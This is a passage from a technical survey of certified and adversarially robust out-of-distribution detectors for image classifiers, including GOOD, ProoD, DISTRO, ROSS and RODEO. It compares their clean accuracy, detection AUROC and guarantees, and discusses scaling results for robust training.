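If the two measured figures are close, there is little doubt about the detector's robustness. Plain and outlier exposure networks have a guaranteed AUROC of 0 in these experiments, because no useful limit is available for them.

### GOOD's accuracy depends on the comparison

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy for GOOD, but the version that Meinke and colleagues retrained is 7.6 points less accurate than a plain classifier. GOOD-80 is the version of GOOD that applies the guarantee to 80% of the training outliers.

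| Model | Network | Training outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Eight layers | None | 90.1 |
| GOOD-80, original | Eight layers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.1 |
| GOOD-80, retrained | Eight layers | OpenImages | 87.4 |
| Plain | ResNet-18 | None | 95.0 |

Most of the gap comes from the architecture. The plain eight-layer network is 4.9 points less accurate than the plain ResNet-18, and the original GOOD-80 is no less accurate than that eight-layer network. The other 2.7 points appeared when Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages. They used the original code, so the change of outlier dataset is the most likely cause. However, GOOD's training is unstable, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

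A user of GOOD does lose the 4.9 points of accuracy, because the method does not work with a ResNet-18. This loss comes from a limitation of the proof technique and is not evidence that accurate classification conflicts with robust detection, since the guarantee had no measurable effect on accuracy when the architecture was held fixed.

Proving robustness on the in-distribution images lowers accuracy far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite earlier work that used interval bound propagation for this and reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 2/255.

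GOOD's best result is on house numbers, where the budget was 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. With the guarantee applied to every training outlier, accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for the plain network. Clean AUROC was at least 99% on all four outlier sets, and guaranteed AUROC was at least 97%. GOOD therefore combined accuracy, clean detection and proven robustness to attacks on outliers on this task, but the test outliers were photographs and noise, which look nothing like house numbers.

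Bitterwolf and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers with handwritten letters as outliers. The fully guaranteed network reached a clean AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for outlier exposure, even though it had never trained on letters. Its guaranteed AUROC on them was only 3.3% at the very large budget of 0.3, too low to be useful. Its accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 99.4% for the plain network.

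### Guaranteeing only the easier outliers

On CIFAR-10, applying the guarantee to every training outlier severely damages clean detection, probably because some of the auxiliary images show CIFAR-10 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving the hardest outliers out of the loss based on their limits. In each batch, they sorted the outliers by this loss and applied it only to a fixed share with the lowest values. The remaining outliers still received an ordinary confidence penalty, with a budget of zero. The table shows the results with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers.

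| Share of outliers with guarantee | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 88.5 | 90.3 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 24.8 |
| 60% | 90.2 | 88.6 | 34.9 |
| 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| 90% | 90.2 | 81.7 | 49.6 |
| 95% | 90.4 | 80.3 | 50.8 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 |

Accuracy shows no steady trend, so the trade-off is only between clean and guaranteed detection, and it is very uneven. Raising the share of outliers included from 0% to 60% lowers clean AUROC by 4.3 points and raises guaranteed AUROC by 34.9. Including the last 5% lowers clean AUROC by another 10.3 points and raises guaranteed AUROC by only 3.4.

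Overlap between a small number of auxiliary images and the training classes would explain the steep final drop. Much of the loss in clean detection performance at 100% therefore comes from the choice of outliers, and a cleaner auxiliary set might avoid it. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the smaller losses at lower shares, since those settings already leave out many of the hardest images.

At 80%, the setting Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer, clean AUROC is slightly above the plain network's 84.3% but almost seven points below outlier exposure's 92.4%.

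### ProoD's separate discriminator

ProoD avoids GOOD's restriction to shallow classifiers by using two networks. A standard classifier of any depth gives each class k a probability c_k(x). A small second network, the discriminator, gives the probability q(x) that the image is in-distribution. ProoD combines them as

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If q is close to 1, the output is almost the same as the classifier's. As q falls, the output moves towards equal probability for every class.

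This scaling cannot change which class comes first. For any two classes j and k,

$$p_j(x) - p_k(x) = q(x)\,\big(c_j(x) - c_k(x)\big)$$

and q is always positive, so the class with the higher probability keeps it. If a developer attaches the discriminator to a finished classifier, the classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same.

The formula also means that only the discriminator needs a proof. No class probability from the classifier can exceed 1, so for every perturbation within the budget

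$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline{q}(x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

where q̄(x) is the highest value that the discriminator can reach around the image. Suppose there are ten classes and interval bound propagation shows that q cannot exceed 0.2. Confidence then cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain.

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first. Its output is a single number g(x), and q(x) is 1/(1 + e^{−g(x)}). With ḡ(z) as the upper limit on g around an outlier z, the training minimises

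$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{aux}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big]$$

ProoD's discriminator loss uses unperturbed in-distribution images. It needs one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD needs bounds for all K² pairs of classes. This helps with larger tasks. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%. ProoD's discriminator for CIFAR has five layers and is 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network.

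They then keep the discriminator fixed and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. Training the two networks separately also works but gives slightly weaker guarantees. With CIFAR-10 classes and CIFAR-100 outliers, separate training gave a guaranteed AUROC of 44.7%, compared with 46.1% for the combined method.

ProoD also fixes the overconfidence that ReLU networks show far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues force all weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The inputs to that layer cannot be negative, so as they grow along a ray away from the data, the discriminator's output g falls without limit and confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The proof requires at least one of these inputs to keep growing, which happened in every case they checked. They found no effect of this constraint on accuracy or detection.

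### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss weights in-distribution images and worst-case outliers equally, as if both were equally common. This makes q low for many in-distribution images, which can harm clean detection. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to g after training the discriminator and before training the classifier. If the discriminator were perfect, adding Δ would correspond to in-distribution images being e^Δ times as common as outliers, or about 20 times as common for Δ = 3.

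A larger shift improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. The invented example below, with ten classes and two pairs of images, shows why. In the first pair, the in-distribution image has g = 1 and a classifier confidence of 0.95, and g is proven to be at most −1 around the outlier. In the second pair, which is not attacked, the discriminator wrongly gives the in-distribution image g = −2 and the outlier g = 2, but the classifier's confidences are 0.95 for the in-distribution image and 0.30 for the outlier.

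| Shift Δ | Pair 1, ID image | Pair 1, limit for attacked outlier | Pair 2, ID image | Pair 2, clean outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

Without a shift, the guarantee holds for the first pair, but the discriminator's mistake puts the second pair in the wrong order. With a shift of 6, q is close to 1 for every image, so the classifier orders the clean pair correctly, but the discriminator no longer limits the attacked outlier's score. A shift of 3 orders both pairs correctly.

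Meinke and colleagues tried shifts from 0 to 6 and measured each on held-out images from the same source as the training outliers. Among the shifts that beat outlier exposure in clean AUROC, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. If none did, they chose the one with the highest clean AUROC. This gave a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. They did not learn the shift during training, because training would have raised it until the guarantee disappeared.

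ProoD loses almost no performance on clean data, partly because its shift was chosen to give the strongest guarantee that left clean detection intact. A user who wanted a stronger guarantee could choose a smaller shift and accept some loss in clean detection.

### How much protection ProoD gives

The AUROC figures below are averages over four outlier sets for each task. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR tasks and a ResNet-50 for Restricted ImageNet.

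| Trained on | Accuracy, OE | Accuracy, ProoD | Clean AUROC, OE | Clean AUROC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.91 | 94.99 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 | 77.16 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 17.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.10 | 97.25 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 60.8 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. When Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times with Tiny Images as outliers, accuracy averaged 95.60% for ProoD and 95.56% for outlier exposure. The largest loss of clean AUROC across the twelve outlier sets is 1.3 points, for the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100 images.

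ProoD still detects clean outliers well because its classifier has trained on outliers and is already unconfident about most clean ones. For these, the combined output is close to uniform whatever the value of q. The discriminator matters mainly when an attack has fooled the classifier. ProoD is thus a practical counterpart of the theoretical calculation's combined score, which kept nearly all of its clean AUROC under outlier-only attacks.

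The protection is weak. With house numbers as outliers, guaranteed AUROC is 53.3% for the CIFAR-10 model, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and only 19.7% for the CIFAR-100 model, although an outlier exposure model falls to almost zero under attack. These figures cover only attacks on outliers with a budget of 0.01. At the larger budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 model's guaranteed AUROC is between 30% and 50% on the four outlier sets.

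On every outlier set in the table, attacks brought ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value, so a tighter proof could raise the guarantee by at most 1.4 points.

ProoD also gives no useful guarantee at a practical threshold. When the CIFAR-10 model accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the proof cannot rule out that it accepts at least 99.9% of attacked outliers. In actual attacks, the model accepted at least 98.7% of them.

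The retrained GOOD-80 model is more robust than ProoD. On CIFAR-10, its guaranteed AUROC averages 58.5% over the same four sets, compared with 49.0% for ProoD, and its AUROC under attack averages 79.4%, compared with 49.9%. However, its clean AUROC is 6.7 points lower and its accuracy is 7.6 points lower. No detector in these experiments has both GOOD's robustness and a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

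The discriminator is probably the weak point. Used alone on the CIFAR-10 task, it has a clean AUROC of only 59% to 78% on the four outlier sets, so it often fails to recognise even unaltered outliers. A better discriminator would improve the guarantee without changing how the classifier ranks classes, so the low guaranteed AUROC does not show that stronger robustness would reduce accuracy.

ProoD's classifier remains vulnerable to attacks on in-distribution images. A user who needs protection against them can replace it with a robust classifier and accept that classifier's lower accuracy. Meinke and colleagues did this with a robust network that had 87.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding ProoD's discriminator left accuracy unchanged, changed clean AUROC by −0.1 to +0.4 points, and slightly improved AUROC under attack. The guaranteed AUROC was only 10% to 19%.

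### DISTRO and diffusion denoising

Another way to preserve accuracy is to process the image before it reaches a trained classifier. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions on them. A perturbation that is small relative to the noise changes this average only slightly.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing usually requires special training. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, placing a denoiser in front of the classifier removes that requirement. The smoothed prediction is the class that the classifier f most often gives to the denoised copies:

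$$\arg\max_k\; \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = k\big]$$

Here D is the denoiser and σ is the strength of the noise.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) combined this idea with ProoD in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, DISTRO, adds noise to the image and removes it with a single step of a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. ProoD's classifier then receives the denoised image, while its discriminator receives the original. The single step matters because repeated denoising can replace information in the image with invented content.

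The DISTRO paper first tested the method with published ProoD models and then retrained ProoD with a ResNet-18 classifier and a smaller set of outliers. Each cell below gives the figure before and after adding the denoiser. The attack perturbs outliers with a budget of 0.01.

| Trained on | ProoD model | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Published | 95.46 / 95.47 | 98.72 / 98.72 | 64.2 / 83.2 |
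| CIFAR-100 | Published | 76.79 / 76.78 | 90.90 / 90.89 | 43.8 / 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 95.20 / 95.20 | 96.91 / 96.80 | 64.6 / 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 77.77 / 77.73 | 89.47 / 88.90 | 49.2 / 51.9 |

Clean performance hardly changes, falling by at most 0.6 points of AUROC. The gain in robustness varies much more, from about 19 points for the published models to 7 and 3 points for the retrained ones.

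Even these gains may be overstated. Franco and colleagues note that the random noise makes gradients unreliable, which weakens standard attacks. When they attacked the classifier's labels, they therefore also ran a version of the attack designed for randomised defences and kept the lower result. For detection, they kept the settings of Meinke and colleagues, whose attacks target networks without random noise. An attack that averages gradients over many noisy copies could be stronger.

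#### The Euclidean certificate

Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. This figure is not comparable with the guarantees of GOOD and ProoD. If p is the smoothed classifier's highest class probability and is above ½, they prove that

$$\text{confidence under attack} \;\le\; p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{for perturbations shorter than } \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

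where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The right-hand side exceeds 1 once p is above about 0.66. Confidence can never exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem places no real limit on outliers with a higher p. At the noise level they used, 0.12, it is informative only for perturbations shorter than about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the length that a pixel budget of 0.01 allows.

If p is ½ or less, the theorem does not apply, and Franco and colleagues give the image a score of 0. An outlier without a certificate therefore counts as correctly detected, even though an attack might raise its confidence. The 89.0% measures how well the scores separate the two groups of images, but it is not a lower bound on AUROC under attack.

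Computing the certificates also takes far more computation than running the detector, because it uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image. In ordinary use, DISTRO adds one pass through the diffusion model.

DISTRO also certified fewer images as noise increased. It certified the correct label for 82.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a noise level of 0.12 and 65.6% at 0.25, including certificates that cover only tiny perturbations. Users who need certified labels therefore get correct ones for many fewer images than the clean accuracy of 95.5% suggests. Franco and colleagues did not measure how the noise level affects clean AUROC.

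### ROSS and median smoothing

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured that relationship for ROSS, which changes only the detection score of a finished network. The network still labels the original image, so accuracy stays the same. ROSS computes its score in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random noise to each.
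2. Compute an existing detection score, such as generalised entropy, for every copy.
3. Take the median M of the 25 scores, and the median distance m of the scores from M.
4. Add a bonus for stable scores, but only if M is above a threshold T.

The full formula is

$$S = \min(T, M) + \max(0,\, M-T)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\right)$$

The threshold T is the value that 95% of in-distribution validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose T is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If m is 0.01 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, their final scores are 1.8 and 0.9. The bonus helps because scores tend to vary more around outliers. The threshold is necessary because some far outliers have low but very stable scores.

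The table shows how the noise level affects detection on CIFAR-10 when generalised entropy is the underlying score. The figures are averages over six outlier sets, and the attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Noise level | Clean AUROC | Clean FPR95 | AUROC, ID images attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 32.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 36.1 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
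| 0.1 | 84.7 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues use a noise level of 0.1. At that level, clean AUROC is 6.4 points lower and FPR95 is 13.6 points higher than at the smallest noise level, although they describe the clean loss as minimal. They do not report the score's clean AUROC without noise, so the full loss may be slightly larger.

The noise itself seems to cause this loss, since the network never trained on such noisy images. The median score without the stability bonus has a clean AUROC of 83.7% at the same noise level, one point below ROSS. When the underlying score is the energy instead, the bonus lowers clean AUROC from 87.5% to 84.4%, though it improves FPR95.

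Compared with unprotected generalised entropy, ROSS at a noise level of 0.1 raises AUROC from 3.5% to 54.3% under attacks on outliers and from 26.0% to 56.9% under attacks on in-distribution images. On CIFAR-100 it reaches only about 44% in both cases, which is worse than guessing.

These figures come from attacks on the underlying score rather than on ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS, which averaged gradients over 5 noisy copies. With a budget of 4/255, it left AUROC about 3 points higher than the standard attack did. They argue that the gradients of the underlying score are more precise when the noise is this weak. But the best possible attack on ROSS could use the same perturbations as the standard attack, so it must be at least as strong, and the adaptive attack was therefore not close to the best one. Attacks without gradients could not reliably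 lower the score at budgets up to 8/255.

ROSS runs 25 copies of each image through the network, but a graphics card can process them together. On CIFAR-10, this raised the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. Larger images or a busy graphics card would probably increase the difference. Using 5 copies instead of 25 changes the results little.

HALO is a useful comparison for ROSS because its CIFAR-10 experiments used the same six outlier sets, type of network and attack budget. HALO's AUROC is about six points higher than ROSS's on clean images and more than 20 points higher under attack, whether the attacker perturbs in-distribution images or outliers. However, ROSS avoids HALO's large loss of classification accuracy.

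## Experiments on model size, training data and compute

Larger networks and millions of generated training images have recovered most of the clean accuracy that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers used to lose. In 2019, robust classifiers were about ten points less accurate than plain ones, but the best are now only one to two points behind a standard wide network. Robust detectors have also improved with more data and longer training, but there are far fewer experiments on them, and these do not show how the loss in clean performance changes with model size.

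### HALO and ATD with extra images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained HALO and ATD with about 500,000 extra images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images and had no human labels. Carmon and colleagues had selected them for an earlier project on robust classifiers:

1. Train a classifier with eleven outputs, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "other", on CIFAR-10 and a million random Tiny Images.
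2. Remove near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images from the rest of the collection.
3. Run the classifier on what remains, and keep the 50,000 most confident images for each of the ten classes.
4. Use the predicted class as the label.

These pseudo-labelled images made up 70% of each training batch. Each cell below gives the AUROC from the standard experiment, then with the extra images. The attacks have a budget of 8/255.

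| Outliers | HALO, clean | HALO, both sides attacked | ATD, clean | ATD, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 / 86.9 | 48.9 / 49.4 | 80.1 / 84.2 | 35.0 / 44.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.7 / 93.1 | 57.4 / 55.6 | 86.3 / 90.0 | 40.6 / 52.3 |
| House numbers | 94.6 / 97.5 | 61.9 / 64.6 | 86.6 / 92.1 | 37.6 / 54.2 |
| Textures | 96.1 / 98.1 | 70.6 / 72.7 | 89.9 / 91.0 | 46.0 / 55.9 |
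| Scenes | 89.7 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 53.2 | 85.5 / 90.2 | 38.8 / 51.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 92.3 / 91.5 | 77.1 / 69.4 | 99.6 / 99.4 | 95.5 / 95.9 |
| Average | 91.1 / 93.3 | 61.8 / 60.8 | 88.0 / 91.2 | 48.9 / 59.1 |

Clean AUROC rises on every set except handwritten digits, by an average of 2.1 points for HALO and 3.2 for ATD. ATD also becomes much more robust, gaining ten points under two-sided attacks, but HALO's two-sided AUROC falls by nearly two points on Tiny ImageNet and scenes and by almost eight on the digits. Results on the digits vary a lot between runs, and without them HALO's average barely changes.

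On clean data, HALO trails the outlier exposure model by an average of 3.3 points, down from 5.4. This may not be a real improvement, because the outlier exposure model trained for only 50 epochs and without the extra images. With the same training it might have improved too, and the gap would then be larger than 3.3 points.

Other changes made along with the extra images could also have contributed to the gains. Training lasted 400 epochs instead of 50, the batch size rose from 128 to 1,024, and the highest learning rate rose from 0.21 to 0.4. The network was a PreAct ResNet-18, a slight variation on the ResNet-18, and its final weights were a running average of the weights during training.

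Achieving this improvement increased HALO's training time on a single Nvidia H100 graphics card from about 1.25 hours in the standard setting to about 23 hours in the new one.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for these runs, but it can be roughly estimated from a similar classifier. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with HAT and extra data. Its accuracy is 89.0% on clean images and 57.7% under attack, compared with 83.6% and 47.6% for the HAT model in the HALO ablation. HALO and HAT had almost the same accuracy in that ablation. If HALO gained as much as HAT, its clean-accuracy gap to a plain ResNet-18 would shrink from about eleven points to about six.

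### Generated images and larger classifiers

Researchers have studied scale much more thoroughly in robust classification. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench, which tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255. The first row is TRADES, and the second is the model that Carmon and colleagues trained on their pseudo-labelled images. Gowal and colleagues trained the 2021 models, and Wang and colleagues trained the 2023 models. The last two models are from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

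| Year | Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Pseudo-labelled | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2021 | Generated | PreAct ResNet-18 | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| 2021 | Generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 2021 | Generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | Generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
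| 2023 | Generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | Generated | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 2024 | Generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| – | Plain training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |

A larger network improves robustness more than clean accuracy. Among the 2021 models, going from the smallest network to the largest raises accuracy under attack by 7.6 points but clean accuracy by only 1.4. The 2023 models show the same pattern.

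Larger ImageNet classifiers are also more accurate, both under attack and on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, tested on the same 1,000 images at an attack budget of 4/255. As the number of weights increases from 26 million to 104 million, accuracy rises from 43.1% to 49.6% under attack and from 74.5% to 75.8% on clean images.

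Newer training recipes have raised clean accuracy more. On the same two WideResNets, the 2023 recipe yields clean accuracy 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than the 2021 recipe, and accuracy under attack about four points higher. Wang and colleagues attribute their progress to the better diffusion models that generated their images, but other training details may also have changed.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the 2023 recipe, which produced these gains, uses no additional real data to train its diffusion models. The 50,000 original images therefore contained enough information for a robust classifier with over 92% clean accuracy, but TRADES had not made full use of it. This is strong evidence that most of the ten-point loss in 2019 came from the training method.

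Huang and colleagues also found a use for diffusion models beyond generating images. They added a loss term that trains the classifier's features on attacked images to match a diffusion model's features. This improved both clean accuracy and robustness in their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it adds no computation after training.

### The remaining gap in accuracy

The best robust model in the table is 1.1 points behind the plain WideResNet-28-10, but that network is a fairly weak reference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with several kinds of standard model. On CIFAR-10, it reports 96.0% clean accuracy for a plain WideResNet-28-10 and 99.5% for the best standard model. The ten most robust classifiers average 93.65%, which is 2.4 points below the WideResNet and 5.9 below the best standard model.

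Among CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a standard counterpart of exactly the same architecture, the smallest gap in clean accuracy is 2.2 points. The true gap may be larger, because many robust models train on extra images that might also improve a standard network. A fair test would train both networks on the same images, which is not possible in Bunzel's comparison of published figures.

At smaller perturbation budgets, the gap has nearly closed. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, Croce and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.5% clean accuracy and 85.0% accuracy under attack. RATIO reached 91.1% and 73.3% with a ResNet-50 at the same limit.

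Accuracy losses are still larger on harder datasets. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 classifiers average 74.9% on clean images, about six points below a standard WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, robust models average 8.5 points below standard networks of the same architecture. One robust ImageNet model beats its standard counterpart by 0.4 points, but Bunzel took the reference accuracies for many architectures from an older training recipe, so a standard network trained with a newer recipe might score higher.

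### Scaling laws for robust training

Further progress through scale alone will be very expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For images of a fixed quality, one of these has the form

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

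where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other constants come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E stays however much compute is available. Better images lower both B and E.

The most efficient way to use more compute is to increase network size N and the number of training images D at about the same rate. For 100 times as much compute, the formula gives a network about nine times as large and eleven times as many images. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same compute as the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, a network less than a third of its size was 0.9 points more accurate under attack and 0.1 points less accurate on clean images.

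Training the WideResNet-94-16 required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This would take roughly 650 hours on one H100 at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume, almost 30 times as long as HALO's run with extra images. Real training is slower because it rarely reaches a card's full speed.

The formula predicts small returns from further compute. With 10²⁵ operations and images from one of the best generators tested, the loss would be 0.61, close to the limit of 0.56 for unlimited compute. Images indistinguishable from real ones would lower that limit to 0.48, so at that point better images could reduce the loss more than further compute. The loss combines clean and attacked images, so the formula doesn't forecast clean accuracy separately.

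Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best model used. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of networks with proven robustness, still described that model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 in tests with attacks. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, first with 75.3% accuracy under attack, but RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 73.1%.

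More training data also improves certified robustness, with diminishing returns. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

#### Attacks that change what an image shows

The 90% limit may exist because some attacks change images so much that people misclassify them too. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show another class. The study was small, but similar attacks had already fooled people in earlier work with larger images.

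This complicates the argument that CIFAR-10 classes lie far enough apart for a perfect robust classifier to exist. An attack can make a horse look like a deer without bringing the image close to any real photograph of a deer. A classifier that still answers "horse" is then correct by the distance rule, even though a human would see a deer.

Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. The label of such an image no longer matches what it shows, so learning from it could lower accuracy on clean images. Two-sided training also penalises a detector for flagging an in-distribution image when an attack has left no recognisable object in it, even though flagging it is reasonable. Some of the drop in clean accuracy and detection at 8/255 may therefore come from a perturbation budget that is too large for such small images, and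 a bigger network or more data would not remove that part of the drop.

### Large pretrained detectors

Pretraining on huge image collections gives excellent clean detection but almost no robustness. *RODEO* includes results for a vision transformer that uses softmax confidence as its score, and for PLP, a detector based on CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million examples to match images with text. The table shows AUROC averaged over several outlier sets. The attacks are two-sided and use 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255.

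| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PLP | 98.4 | 0.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.7 |

RODEO is 6.3 points behind the vision transformer on clean CIFAR-10 images and 7.0 points behind on CIFAR-100. These gaps reflect differences in network and pretraining as well as adversarial training, so the loss in clean performance from adversarial training alone could be smaller or larger.

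The gap is wider on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes at higher resolution. Each class in turn is treated as in-distribution and the others as outliers. The CLIP-based detector EXOE has a clean AUROC of 98.1%, which falls to zero under two-sided attacks of 2/255. RODEO has an AUROC of 86.1% on clean images and 73.5% under attack.

#### Large models as a source of outliers

RODEO uses large models to make its training outliers instead. It finds words close in meaning to the class names, such as "nail" for "screw". It then adds noise to training images, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards the new word. A filter removes images that still resemble the original class. Finally, RODEO trains a classifier with an extra outlier class, attacking both the original and generated images during training.

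*RODEO* compares these outliers with two alternatives, again treating one class at a time as in-distribution for CIFAR-10 and the digits. Dream-OOD generates outliers with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on five billion images. Each cell gives the clean AUROC, then the AUROC under two-sided attack.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
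| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 |

Ordinary photographs work as well as RODEO's images on CIFAR-10, but on digits and medical scans, which look nothing like ImageNet, RODEO's images raise both clean and robust AUROC by a large margin. Using more suitable outliers can therefore avoid much of the poor clean detection seen with ImageNet outliers on those tasks. Dream-OOD's weak results show that a generator trained on more data does not necessarily produce more useful outliers. Its images tend to differ from the training data in style, so training on them does little to help the detector recognize near outliers.

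### A test of model size alone

Published detector experiments do not establish the effect of model size. Some researchers start from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, which tends to raise clean AUROC by several points but often lowers AUROC under attack. This pretraining adds data and changes the starting point, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Larger networks can also cause training problems. ACET failed on a ResNet-50, and GOOD's proofs work only for shallow networks.

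To measure how the clean cost depends on size, an experiment would need robust and non-robust detectors at every size:

1. Take one family of networks, such as WideResNets with 28 layers, and vary only the width. Keep the training images, auxiliary outliers and number of epochs the same.
2. At each width, train a plain classifier, an outlier exposure model, and HALO with several robustness weights. Repeat each run at least three times.
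3. Measure clean accuracy, clean AUROC on each outlier set, and AUROC under attacks on the detection score.
4. Compare the clean cost across widths at the same robust AUROC.
5. Repeat the experiment with more labelled images, for the same number of training steps.

The fourth step matters because making a classifier larger mostly improves its robustness. If the same is true of detectors, larger and smaller ones could lose almost the same amount of clean performance at a fixed robustness weight, even though a lower weight would trade some of the larger detector's added robustness for better clean performance.

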